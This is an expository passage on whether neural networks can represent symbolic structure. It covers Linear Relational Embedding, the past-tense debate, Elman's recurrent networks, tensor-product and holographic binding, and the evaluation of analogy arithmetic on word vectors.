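Hinton later returned to the family trees with Alberto Paccanaro. In their 2000 paper, *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, they reported that networks like the one from 1986 typically made one or two errors even with only four facts left out. They proposed a simpler method, Linear Relational Embedding, in which each concept is a vector and each relation is a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. Multiplying Colin's vector by the matrix for "mother" should give a vector close to Victoria's. This is more flexible than analogy arithmetic, which adds the same offset to every vector, because a matrix can move different vectors in different directions.

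The method learns the vectors and matrices from the facts. If it only tried to bring $Ra$, the result of applying relation $R$ to concept $a$, close to the correct answer $b$, it could succeed by shrinking everything to zero. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore made it increase the probability of the correct answer compared with every known concept $v_i$:

$$P(b\mid Ra)=\frac{e^{-\lVert Ra-b\rVert^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert Ra-v_i\rVert^2}}.$$

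Arithmetic on a dial with the numbers 0 to 9 is a good example. If the numbers are 36° apart, then 4 is at 144° and "+3" is a turn of 108°. Adding these gives 252°, the position of 7. Paccanaro and Hinton trained the system on 70 of the 90 facts about adding or subtracting up to 4, and it then answered all 90 correctly. It had found a different arrangement that works equally well, in which "+1" is a turn of about −108°. Three of these turns make −324°, which is the same as 36°, and the matrix for "+3" was a turn of about 36°.

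In 2001, Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, improved the training by gradually reducing the influence of the wrong answers. Their results were much stronger than those from 1986:

| Task | Source | Number of facts | Facts left out of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two families | Hinton (1986) | 104 | 4 | 4 of 4 and 3 of 4 new facts correct |
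| Two families | Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) | 112 | 12 | All correct |
| Two families | Paccanaro and Hinton (2001) | 112 | 28 | Generally all correct |
| Adding and subtracting up to 4, with 50 numbers | Paccanaro and Hinton (2001) | 430 | 287 | All correct |

The later papers have 112 family facts because they count each of Colin's aunts as a separate fact. In one of the tests from 2000, the system identified both aunts, Margaret and Jennifer, although Paccanaro and Hinton had left both facts out of its training. It had to learn what "aunt" means from other people's aunts, and where Margaret and Jennifer belong from their other relatives.

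Paccanaro and Hinton tried the method on 644 facts about 49 members of Paccanaro's or Hinton's family. Most of the errors came from treating "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which makes a man his own brother. In 2000, they blamed the lack of an explicit mechanism for binding variables. A year later, in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, they pointed out that nothing in the data ruled out being one's own brother. Both explanations can be right. A rule-based program would also need to acquire the condition that a person's brother is someone else, but it could then apply that condition to everyone.

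FOIL, a program from 1990, learns explicit rules instead of vectors. Linear Relational Embedding can fill in a family tree with many more facts missing than FOIL can, but FOIL's rules work for a new family immediately, while Linear Relational Embedding first has to learn a vector for each new person. FOIL can define a relation only in terms of other relations in its data. If it has only "parent", "child" and "spouse", it can't define "mother", because none of these relations indicates a person's sex. Linear Relational Embedding can learn "mother" from examples by encoding sex in people's vectors.

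Paccanaro and Hinton also extended the method to four-word sentences, such as "pretty girl help scientist". The system multiplied each word's vector by matrices that depended on the word's position, then added the results, so "girl" contributed differently as the second word than as the fourth. After training on 20 sentences, it could produce all 144 sentences that followed the same pattern and no others. The method partly fits the structured-vector view, because the matrices encode each word's position in the sentence.

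### The past-tense dispute

The best-known argument about networks and rules concerned the English past tense. Most verbs add "-ed", but some, such as "sing" and "go", are irregular. Children often say "came" at first, then "comed", and later "came" again, as if they had learned a rule and then its exceptions. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland presented a network that learned to form the past tense without a stored rule, and they claimed it went through the same stages.

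Rumelhart and McClelland's network represented a word as a set of overlapping groups of three sounds. "Cat", for example, became start-c-a, c-a-t and a-t-end. The network broke these groups down into features of the sounds and learned which features of a verb go with which features of its past tense. To interpret the output, Rumelhart and McClelland listed likely past-tense forms by hand and chose the one that matched it best.

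In a long critique published in 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince estimated that the network preferred the correct form for only about 67% of verbs, according to Kirov and Cotterell's *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018). It also made mistakes that children rarely make, such as "ated" for "ate" and "pang" for "pinged". Part of the problem was that the network represented words by the groups of three sounds they contain. It could not distinguish *algal* ("straight") from *algalgal* ("ramrod straight") in Oykangand, an Australian language, because both words contain exactly the same groups. "Slit" and "silt" have no groups in common, although they have the same sounds.

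Pinker and Prince also objected that the network went through the children's stages only because of how Rumelhart and McClelland trained it. They began with irregular verbs and then suddenly added many regular ones, whereas the proportion of regular verbs that children hear stays about the same. Pinker and Prince proposed that people use two mechanisms, a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones.

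Kirov and Cotterell returned to the problem with a more modern network, which read and produced words one sound at a time and learned an embedding for each sound. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept 10% for the final test. They compared the network with a program that learns explicit rules for changing sounds. The table gives two figures for the network, one from training it on the past tense alone and one from training it on several verb forms together.

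| Verbs in the final test | Network | Rule-learning program |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 98.9% and 99.7% | 100% |
| Irregular | 28.6% in both cases | 0% |
| All | 95.1% in both cases | 94.5% |

People also tend to treat unfamiliar verbs as regular, so the low score on irregular verbs isn't really a failure. All of the network's mistakes on irregular verbs were regularized forms such as "throwed", and it never produced blends like "ated". Some of the irregular verbs it got right resembled verbs from its training. It could form "slung", for example, by analogy with "flung" and "clung". It also learned nearly all the irregular verbs in its training data, while the rule-learning program never preferred an irregular form, even for verbs it had already seen.

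Kirov and Cotterell also compared the network's answers with people's judgements about invented verbs, such as whether the past tense of "rife" should be "rifed" or "rofe". The network agreed with people moderately well, and better than the rule-learning program did. But Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are We There Yet?*, trained the same kind of network several times and found that its agreement with people varied considerably from run to run. Even when they combined the runs, an older rule-based model matched people better.

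The newer network shows that many of the 1986 network's failures came from its design, not from learned vectors in general. It doesn't show that people form the past tense the same way, or that the newer network lacks rules. Kirov and Cotterell deliberately left the question of rules aside, and they couldn't tell whether the network had developed separate routes for regular and irregular verbs.

### Clauses inside clauses

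Sentences are a harder test than single verbs, because words that belong together can be far apart. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the verb "feed" has to agree with "boys", even though "Mary" is closer. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a network to predict the next word in sentences like this. After each word, the network copied the activity of its 70 hidden units (the units between input and output) and used the copy as extra input for the next word:

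$$h_t=f(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the network's previous state, $W$ and $U$ contain the connection strengths, and $f$ limits the size of the result. The state is a single vector that has to hold everything the network uses from earlier in the sentence.

The network couldn't learn the task when Elman used the full mixture of sentences from the start. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences and raised the share of sentences with clauses inside them to 25%, 50% and finally 75%. On new sentences, its predictions were close to the actual probabilities of the next word, with an average cosine of 0.852. After "boys who Mary chases", it correctly predicted a verb, not another noun, and the verb agreed with "boys". "Chases" normally needs an object after it, but its object here, "boys", has already appeared.

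Elman then found the directions in which the hidden activity varied most. Along one of them, the activity for sentences beginning "boy who boys chase" and "boys who boys chase" stayed apart until the main verb, then converged when the difference no longer mattered for prediction. Embedded clauses followed much the same path as the main clause but in a slightly different region, which kept the levels separate. This separation became less reliable after about three levels, especially when one clause interrupted another. People also struggle with such sentences, so Elman's network fits Rumelhart and McClelland's doubt that unlimited recursion is central to human thought.

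In Elman's network, each word changes the network's state in a way that depends on what came before. The network has no fixed symbol for "boy" that it inserts into a sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from systematicity that networks need reusable parts, and Elman's results are a partial reply, because his network handled some complex sentences it had never seen. However, he acknowledged that he had tested generalisation only in a limited way. He also didn't alter the directions he had found to check that the predictions depended on them.

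Elman argued that the network followed rules in the broad sense that any system that turns inputs into outputs does. People may call a network's rules "implicit", he said, only because they don't yet understand them. In his view, the real differences between systems are in what their rules are like and which information they can use easily.

### Language models and what the view predicts

In recent lectures, Hinton has said that today's language models work on the same principle as his family-tree network. Like that network, a language model starts with items whose labels give no information about their meaning, turns them into learned vectors, and uses interactions between the features in those vectors to predict what comes next. But the family-tree network had nothing like a transformer's attention, so we can't infer from the shared principle whether language models also bind variables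 or use symbol-like structure.

If the connectionist view is right, a network's success on new cases should depend on how similar they are to its training examples. It should do better with a new sentence about nurses and doctors than with one about invented professions, and its accuracy should fall gradually as sentences become less familiar. More varied training should reduce these gaps without anyone adding a mechanism for variables.

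The view also predicts that a network's answers come from many features that each contribute a little, so removing one feature should make many answers slightly worse rather than disable a single rule. A network may also represent "John" differently when he loves someone and when someone loves him, as the family-tree network did with Colin. Researchers might instead find a code for "the one who loves" that works equally well for every name, including new ones. Learned vectors would still be enough in that case, but it would be wrong to call the network's rules mere approximations.

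Repeated failures on new combinations after plenty of varied training would be stronger evidence that learned vectors are not enough. Connectionists can always reply that the network needed more examples, so a fair test requires them to say beforehand how much training should be enough.

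## The view that vectors can carry symbolic structure

Adding the vectors for John and Mary gives the same total whether John hit Mary or Mary hit John. Proponents of the structured-vector view accept Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that a mind must track who fills which role, but they deny that each role needs a separate place in the system, since one vector can hold all the roles and their fillers at once. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed a general method for doing this, partly to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn.

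### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, assigns a vector to each role and each filler. To bind a filler $f$ to a role $r$, the network multiplies every entry of $f$ by every entry of $r$. This produces a table of numbers, the tensor product $f\otimes r$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $f_i r_j$. The sum of the tables for all the bindings represents the whole structure.

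Suppose agent = (1, 0), patient = (0, 1), John = (1, 2) and Mary = (3, −1). Leaving aside the verb, which would need a role of its own, "John hit Mary" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\-1\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

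Multiplying the matrix for "John hit Mary" by the agent vector gives (1, 2), which is the vector for John, who did the hitting. Multiplying it by the patient vector gives (3, −1), the vector for Mary. "Mary hit John" has a different matrix, with rows (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and multiplying that matrix by the agent vector gives Mary. Simply adding the vectors for John and Mary would give (4, 1) for both sentences.

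We can also start from the filler and find its role. The vector (1/7, 3/7) has a dot product of 1 with John and 0 with Mary. Multiplying the rows of the "John hit Mary" matrix by 1/7 and 3/7 and adding them gives (1, 0), so John is the agent. Smolensky points out that a network can use this method to check in one step whether an item occurs anywhere in a structure, whereas a conventional program might have to search for it.

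Fodor and Pylyshyn also required processes that depend on structure, such as one that gets P from any expression of the form P&Q. Tensor products allow processes like this. Multiplying the "John hit Mary" matrix on the right by

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

swaps its columns and gives the matrix for "Mary hit John". The same fixed connections would swap the roles of any two people, including people the network had never represented before. Smolensky proved that similar operations can remove the first item from a list or take one branch of a tree.

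### When the answer is exact

A network can recover every filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. They don't have to be at right angles. If patient were (1, 1) instead of (0, 1), the matrix for "John hit Mary" would have rows (4, 3) and (1, −1). Multiplying it by the agent vector would give (4, 1), a mixture of John and Mary. To recover John, the network can instead multiply the matrix by the vector (1, −1), which has a dot product of 1 with agent and 0 with patient. The result is exactly (1, 2), the vector for John.

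Linear independence is expensive, because $n$ independent roles need at least $n$ dimensions. With more roles than that, fillers leak into each other's answers. If the network asks for role $i$ by using the role's own vector, the filler of role $j$ turns up in the answer with a relative weight of

$$\cos\theta_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert r_j\rVert}{\lVert r_i\rVert},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two role vectors. For random roles in $N$ dimensions, Smolensky calculated that the number of bindings a network can store before the expected leakage is as large as the correct answer grows with $\sqrt N$. His formula gives about 13 bindings for 100 dimensions and about 26 for 400. This is a cautious estimate, because some of the errors cancel out. A computer with 13 memory slots has no room for a fourteenth item, whereas a network like this can still add one and becomes slightly less accurate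 about all of them.

### Several facts, and facts inside facts

Binding people only to the roles "agent" and "patient" isn't enough to represent two facts at once, because the sum doesn't show which agent goes with which patient. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same objection to sets of features.

Smolensky's method can avoid this by multiplying three vectors, as in John ⊗ loves ⊗ Mary. "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" then has a different total from "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary". The number of units depends only on the length of the vectors, so it doesn't grow with each new sentence, but it is large. If each vector has 100 entries, the product of three has 100³, or a million. Representing "Ann believes that John loves Mary" takes two more vectors, for Ann and "believes", so the product has 100⁵ entries, or 10 billion. The size grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, and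 Smolensky suggested limiting the depth.

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, found a way to keep the size fixed. He drew on an earlier proposal by Hinton that a network should be able to compress a whole structure into a vector no longer than the vectors for its parts, and then use it as a part of something larger. Plate's method binds two vectors of length $n$ by circular convolution:

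$$t_j=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}c_k\,x_{j-k},$$

where the positions wrap around, so that −1 means the last entry. This amounts to adding up the tensor product along its diagonals, which leaves only $n$ numbers. To recover $x$ approximately, the network combines the result with $c$ again:

$$y_j=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}c_k\,t_{k+j}.$$

For example, if $c$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and $x$ = (1, 0, 0), then $t$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and $y$ = (1, 0.48, 0.48). Here $y$ is closer to $x$ than to (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), but not equal to it. The noise shrinks as the vectors get longer, provided their entries are random and independent. A separate "clean-up" memory, which stores all the system's items, then replaces the noisy answer with the nearest one.

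Plate's vectors therefore hold enough information to recognise the items in a structure, but not enough to reconstruct them accurately. He estimated that a vector with 512 entries could comfortably store three pairs of items drawn from a stock of 1,024. The fixed size also means that the system can't correctly identify an item that is missing from its clean-up memory.

### Are the parts really there?

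These methods may only be ways to build a symbol system out of units. Touretzky and Hinton had deliberately built such a system in the mid-1980s, which they described in *Symbols Among the Neurons*. Their network stored triples of symbols as patterns over 2,000 units, with each triple switching on about 28 of them. It followed rules with one variable, such as a rule that applies only when both $(x, A, B)$ and $(x, C, D)$ are stored. The triples (F, A, B) and (F, C, D) satisfy this rule, but (F, A, B) and (G, C, D) do not, because $x$ has to be the same symbol in both. A separate group of units settled on a value for $x$. The system worked on small tests with about six rules.

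Smolensky argued that networks that only implemented symbol systems would be faster and cope better with damage, but would be just as brittle. He proposed instead that symbols can describe structures like sentences exactly, but that symbolic rules only approximate the processes that work on those structures, which weigh many soft constraints at once.

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990) objected that the parts of a tensor product aren't actually present in it. When someone writes "John hit Mary", they also write "John", and a machine can respond to that word. In a tensor product, only the total activity of each unit exists. If the vector for John isn't physically present, it can't cause anything, so it can't explain why the system behaves systematically.

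The example above hides the problem, because with agent = (1, 0), the first column of the matrix happens to be John's vector. With agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1), "John hit Mary" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither column of the matrix, (4, 1) or (−2, 3), is the vector for John or Mary. The matrix could equally represent two other people with those vectors, in the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its four numbers alone don't determine which description is right.

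Smolensky replied by separating two levels of explanation. Roles and fillers explain which thoughts a system can have and how those thoughts are related, while the units' activities and connections cause its behaviour. A constituent can then help explain behaviour without being a separate cause. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini defends Smolensky on similar grounds and argues that connectionists can explain systematicity without implementing a classical system.

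The connections that read the matrix can also help decide between the two descriptions. If they multiply it by (½, ½), they get (1, 2), so the network responds to John as the agent. If a researcher replaced John's contribution with Bill's and the network then answered "Bill", that would be good evidence that the network uses the binding, even though no group of units contains John alone. A compressed file also has no separate place for each word, but most programs have to unpack it before they can use the words. A network, however, can swap John and Mary while they are still combined in one matrix.

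Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that a theory has to explain why it is a law of nature that any mind that can think either "John loves Mary" or "Mary loves John" can think the other. They said it isn't enough for a network to be able to represent both. Smolensky's method doesn't guarantee this systematicity, since a designer could build a network that binds Mary only to the role of patient. But classical symbols alone don't guarantee it either.

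The exchange didn't settle the matter. McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, answered only part of Smolensky's 67-page reply. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* finds Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument faulty, but argues that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's. According to *On being systematically connectionist*, no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had a non-classical explanation of systematicity.

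A later objection concerns similarity. Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, argue that a brain that binds by multiplication could not combine ideas as people do. Multiplication does have an awkward consequence, because the dot product of two bindings is the dot product of the fillers times the dot product of the roles:

$$(f_1\otimes r_1)\cdot(f_2\otimes r_2)=(f_1\cdot f_2)(r_1\cdot r_2).$$

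If the vectors for "nurse" and "volcano" are at right angles, "nurse as agent" and "volcano as agent" have a similarity of zero, although they share a role. The same is true of "John as agent" and "John as patient" if the vectors for the two roles are at right angles. The network can still recover the shared part by unbinding it, but a process that relies only on overall similarity would not detect it.

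### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

Smolensky and Plate showed how to design vectors with symbolic structure. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), McCoy, Linzen and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks, the kind Elman had trained, learn such vectors without being designed to.

McCoy and colleagues generated 50,000 sequences of one to six digits and used 40,000 of them for training. An encoder network turned each sequence into a single vector, and a decoder network had to reproduce the sequence from that vector. They then trained a second system to imitate the encoder's vectors with tensor products. They specified the roles in advance, such as "second from the left". The system learned a vector for each digit and each role, and a linear map from the summed products to the encoder's vector.

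Finally, they replaced the encoder with this imitation and fed its vectors to the original decoder without further training. If the decoder still produced the right digits, the imitation had captured what the decoder needed. Unlike a probe, this method also tests whether the network uses the information.

The left-to-right encoder reached 99.9% accuracy with its own decoder. Its imitation reached over 99% when each role combined a digit's positions from the left and from the right, but 87% with positions from the left alone and only 11% with positions from the right alone. A network built to process sequences as trees was also easy to imitate, but only with roles for positions in the tree.

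McCoy and colleagues also changed the task while keeping the same kind of network. The last four columns show how often the decoder produced the right answer when given the imitated vectors.

| Task | Output for 4, 3, 6, 5, 1, 3 | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 4, 3, 6, 5, 1, 3 | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse | 3, 1, 5, 6, 3, 4 | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
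| Alternate between the two ends | 4, 3, 3, 1, 6, 5 | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort | 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and the network trained to sort seems to have discarded most of it. These networks appear to learn structure only when the task requires it. The decoder also had more influence than the encoder on which roles a network learned.

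None of the six sets of roles worked for a network that processed sequences in both directions at once. Perhaps the network used roles that McCoy and colleagues hadn't tried, or represented order in some other way. It may also have had no reliable way of copying sequences, since it copied only 83% of them correctly.

The results for English were weaker. McCoy and colleagues studied four networks that turn sentences into vectors, and checked whether simple classifiers gave the same answers for the imitations as for the original vectors. In three of the four tasks, roles that ignored word order worked about as well as any others. The fourth task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and there structure helped some networks. For one that used grammatical trees, the answers matched 76% of the time when the roles were positions in the tree and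 58% when the roles ignored position. For another, Skip-thought, they matched only about 37% of the time whatever the roles.

They also tried analogy arithmetic on whole sentences. If a vector stores words by their position from the left, "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", because both leave only "now" in third place. The results suggested that all four networks encoded some structure, though only weakly.

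The digit experiments are good evidence that a network can learn representations very close to tensor products without being designed to. But they don't test systematicity, because with ten digits, six positions and 40,000 random sequences, training will have included every digit in every position many times. A test closer to the "John loves Mary" case would keep one digit out of one position during training, then check whether the role learned for that position still worked for that digit.

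McCoy (2025), in *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, describes later work that extended the test to transformers. The networks wrote out lists of numbers as words, in the same order or in reverse, so 16, 5, 40 became "sixteen five forty" or "forty five sixteen". Tensor products again closely matched the vectors. McCoy calls the results for networks trained on natural language "promising" but doesn't give figures, so the evidence is much stronger for short lists than for sentences.

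### Vectors that act like symbols

McCoy argues that we should represent language with "vectors that act like symbols", partly because of how existing systems learn. Programs that search for the most probable grammar can learn from a few examples because they consider only structured grammars, but they are too slow for ordinary text. Neural networks can handle ordinary text but need far more language than a person hears.

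To combine symbolic models with neural networks, McCoy used a symbolic model to generate many small artificial languages. One contained AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, a pattern similar to "on the table by the door in the kitchen". He then trained a network to learn new languages of this kind quickly. Like the symbolic model, the trained network could learn from few examples, but it took between 10 milliseconds and 3 minutes, while the symbolic model took between 1 minute and 7 days. The network could also learn from 8 million words of English spoken to children. This suggests that a network's starting weights can include a preference for structured patterns, even if the network has no stored grammar.

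Psychologists have variously described concepts as typical examples, definitions, relations, procedures and parts of theories, and there is evidence for more than one of these descriptions. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* that vectors can capture all of them. Distances between vectors can explain why people agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a goose is. For relations and logic, Piantadosi and colleagues rely on vector-symbolic architectures, a family of methods closely related to tensor products.

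One of these methods gives each item a long random vector and binds two items by multiplying them entry by entry, written ⊙. A single vector can then store where two American presidents were born:

$$y=(\text{Virginia}\odot\text{Washington})+(\text{Texas}\odot\text{Johnson}).$$

Dividing $y$ by the vector for Johnson, again entry by entry, gives Texas plus some noise, because the part about Washington doesn't resemble any item in the system's vocabulary. These systems can store lists, trees and graphs with similar operations.

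Piantadosi and colleagues explain what the vectors mean with an example from arithmetic. A computer that has only whole numbers can store the fraction $a/b$ as the pair $(a, b)$ and add fractions by the rule

$$(a,b)+(c,d)=(ad+cb,\;bd).$$

In the pair, $a$ is the numerator only because of how the rule uses it. Similarly, they argue, a concept's vector gets its meaning from its role in a larger computation. They propose that people store one vector for each concept and transform it in different ways to judge similarity, list features or produce a definition.

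This makes a good case that vectors are flexible enough to represent human concepts. It is weaker evidence that concepts are vectors, because a format that can encode any symbolic program is compatible with almost any finding. Piantadosi and colleagues don't present their view as a rival to symbolic theories, and they accept that no current model has the full range of human conceptual abilities. They also point out that the methods they want to combine conflict, because binding works best with random vectors, which are nearly at right angles to each other, while similarity judgements need related concepts to have similar vectors. They suggest using a different transformation for each task, but nobody has worked out the details yet.

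They are less careful about binding in one passage, where they suggest that adding the vectors could be enough to bind "cause" to its arguments. Addition alone would not preserve which event was the cause.

### How the view differs, and what it predicts

Unlike the connectionist view, the structured-vector view holds that roles and fillers are more than a convenient description. If so, a network should have a way of reading out "the agent" that works for every filler, and the network's answers should depend on that readout. The view doesn't require a separate physical part for each constituent or processes that follow rules step by step, as the classical view does. It also allows structure to be a matter of degree, as in the sentence networks that McCoy and colleagues studied.

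If a researcher subtracts John ⊗ agent from a network's activation and adds Bill ⊗ agent, the network should therefore give answers about Bill. This substitution should also work for new names, like the role swap that the classical view predicts. If each name needed a separately learned code for "agent", that would support the connectionist view instead.

The pattern of errors could also help distinguish the views. On the connectionist view, mistakes should be most common with unfamiliar combinations. If a network uses tensor products with overlapping roles, or Plate's compressed version, it should also make mistakes with familiar combinations when it has to hold many bindings at once. Its wrong answers should usually be other items from the same sentence, and it should most often confuse items whose roles have similar vectors. A classical system with enough memory would not be expected to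 make these particular mistakes.

One weakness of the view is that researchers have to guess the roles. If tensor products don't fit a network, someone can always suggest that the network uses roles nobody has tried. A fair test would fix the roles in advance, fit the vectors on some combinations of roles and fillers, and use the same vectors to predict and change the network's answers for the remaining combinations.

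## How well analogy arithmetic works, and what controls leave of it

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed analogy arithmetic in *A model for analogical reasoning* (1973), forty years before word2vec, as an account of how people solve analogies. In their model, each concept is a point in a space, and the relation between two concepts is the step from one point to the other. To complete "a is to b as c is to ?", a person starts at c and takes the same step that leads from a to b. The four points form a parallelogram, so psychologists call this the parallelogram model.

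Rumelhart and Abrahamson placed their points using multidimensional scaling, which arranges items so that the distance between any two reflects how different they are. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) reports that the model worked well for a small set of animal words, but that psychologists made little progress with it afterwards.

Because a parallelogram has two pairs of parallel sides, "man is to woman as king is to ?" and "man is to king as woman is to ?" lead to the same point. The model represents the relation "female counterpart of" only as the difference between two points. If the method works, a system can apply a relation without an explicit rule for it.

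### The first tests on learned vectors

In 2013, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tried the method on vectors from a recurrent network like Elman's. They wrote 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "good is to best as smart is to ?". The program's answer is the word with the highest cosine to b − a + c:

$$\hat d=\underset{x\notin\{a,b,c\}}{\arg\max}\;\cos(x,\;b-a+c).$$

The search covers the whole vocabulary except the three words in the question. With tens of thousands of candidates, a random guess is almost never right.

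The same year, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) published a larger test in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. The test has 8,869 questions they called semantic, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to ?", and 10,675 they called syntactic, such as "mouse is to mice as dollar is to ?". They listed word pairs by hand for 14 relations, then combined the pairs into questions. For example, 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. Only the exact word counted as correct, so synonyms counted as mistakes.

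"Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space" compares several networks trained on the same 320 million words, with 640 numbers per vector. The recurrent network answered 9% of the semantic questions and 36% of the syntactic ones, while word2vec's skip-gram model answered 55% and 59%. The best skip-gram model, trained on six billion words with 1,000 numbers per vector, reached 66% and 65%. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, added about 10 percentage points.

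Some wrong answers are words closely associated with the one in the question that don't fit the relation. Given copper and its symbol, Cu, one model correctly completed zinc with "Zn" and gold with "Au", but it completed uranium with "plutonium". Given Berlusconi and his first name, Silvio, it completed Putin with "Medvedev".

The test is also less varied than its 19,544 questions might suggest. *SubGram*, a 2018 paper on word vectors, counted only 313 distinct word pairs behind all the syntactic questions, or about 35 per relation. Those 35 pairs give 35 × 34 = 1,190 possible questions, and a single unusual pair appears in 68 of them. The relations are also weighted very unequally, with 4,524 questions on world capitals and only 506 on pairs such as "boy" and "girl".

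### Adding or multiplying similarities

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, made the arithmetic easier to understand. If every word vector has length 1, the best answer is the word that maximises

$$\cos(x,b)-\cos(x,a)+\cos(x,c).$$

This follows from multiplying out the dot product of x with b − a + c, because the length of b − a + c is the same for every candidate. Solving "man is to woman as king is to ?" therefore means finding a word similar to "woman" and "king" but not to "man".

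One large similarity can dominate this sum. Levy and Goldberg's example is "London is to England as Baghdad is to ?". They used vectors of PMI values, with negative values set to zero, and compared two candidates:

| Similarity to | Mosul | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| England (added) | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| London (subtracted) | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Baghdad (added) | 0.244 | 0.206 |
| Total | 0.244 | 0.217 |

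Iraq is more similar to England, since both are countries. But these similarities are so small that Mosul wins on its closeness to Baghdad. Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying instead:

$$\frac{\cos(x,b)\,\cos(x,c)}{\cos(x,a)+0.001}.$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. For word2vec, they first rescaled the cosines to between 0 and 1 to avoid negative values. Multiplication depends on ratios, and Iraq's similarity to England is more than one and a half times Mosul's, so Iraq now scores higher, at 0.259 to Mosul's 0.236.

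On the large test, multiplying raised the accuracy of their word2vec vectors from 63% to 67%. It raised the accuracy of the PMI vectors from 45% to 68%. Levy and Goldberg concluded that word2vec preserves patterns that are already in the counts of which words occur together. The accuracy for each relation, using multiplication, varied widely:

| Relation | Example | Word2vec | PMI vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
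| Common capitals | Athens : Greece | 91% | 99% |
| Nationality | Switzerland : Swiss | 89% | 91% |
| Comparative | great : greater | 86% | 78% |
| World capitals | Abuja : Nigeria | 78% | 93% |
| Gender | brother : sister | 76% | 60% |
| Plural nouns | mouse : mice | 72% | 76% |
| Plural verbs | work : works | 71% | 56% |
| Past tense | walking : walked | 66% | 49% |
| Present participle | think : thinking | 63% | 65% |
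| City and state | Chicago : Illinois | 57% | 65% |
| Superlative | easy : easiest | 57% | 63% |
| Opposites | ethical : unethical | 37% | 29% |
| Adjective to adverb | rapid : rapidly | 24% | 14% |
| Currency | Iran : rial | 15% | 11% |

Many errors were repeats of the same word. The word2vec vectors produced "Fresno" 82 times as a wrong answer about cities and states. Wrong answers repeated ten or more times within one relation made up 39% of word2vec's errors. With verbs, the program was over ten times as likely to choose the wrong form of the right verb as the right form of the wrong verb, so it was much better at keeping the verb from the question than at changing its form.

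Levy and Goldberg also tried choosing the word whose offset from c was most nearly parallel to b − a, however far away the word was. This is closer to what people mean by calling a relation a direction, but word2vec's accuracy fell to 15%. For "man is to woman as king is to ?", the method tends to find feminine words unrelated to royalty. The method did better than the usual arithmetic, 45% against 38%, on another test that only required ranking word pairs supplied by people. Direction therefore carries some information about the relation, but finding the answer in a whole vocabulary also requires nearness.

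### Why the program excludes the question words

Mikolov and colleagues mentioned in parentheses that they discarded the question words during the search. A small invented example shows how much depends on this. Let

- man = (0, 0.5, 0) and woman = (0, −0.5, 0)
- king = (3, 1, 0) and queen = (3, −1, 1)
- throne = (3, 0, 2).

Then king − man + woman = (3, 0, 0). The cosine of this target with king is 3/√10, or 0.95; with queen, 3/√11, or 0.90; and with throne, 3/√13, or 0.83. King is the nearest word, so the program answers "queen" only because it isn't allowed to answer "king".

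Real vectors behave the same way. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed any word as the answer, including the three in the question. The program returned c, the equivalent of "king", 93% of the time and b, the equivalent of "woman", 5% of the time.

Linzen acknowledges that a person solving the puzzle would also rule out "king". But a person does so knowing that the answer must be a different word, while the program excludes "king" only because a programmer wrote that rule. The program's correct answers therefore depend partly on the exclusion, which makes them weaker evidence that the vectors themselves store the relation as an offset.

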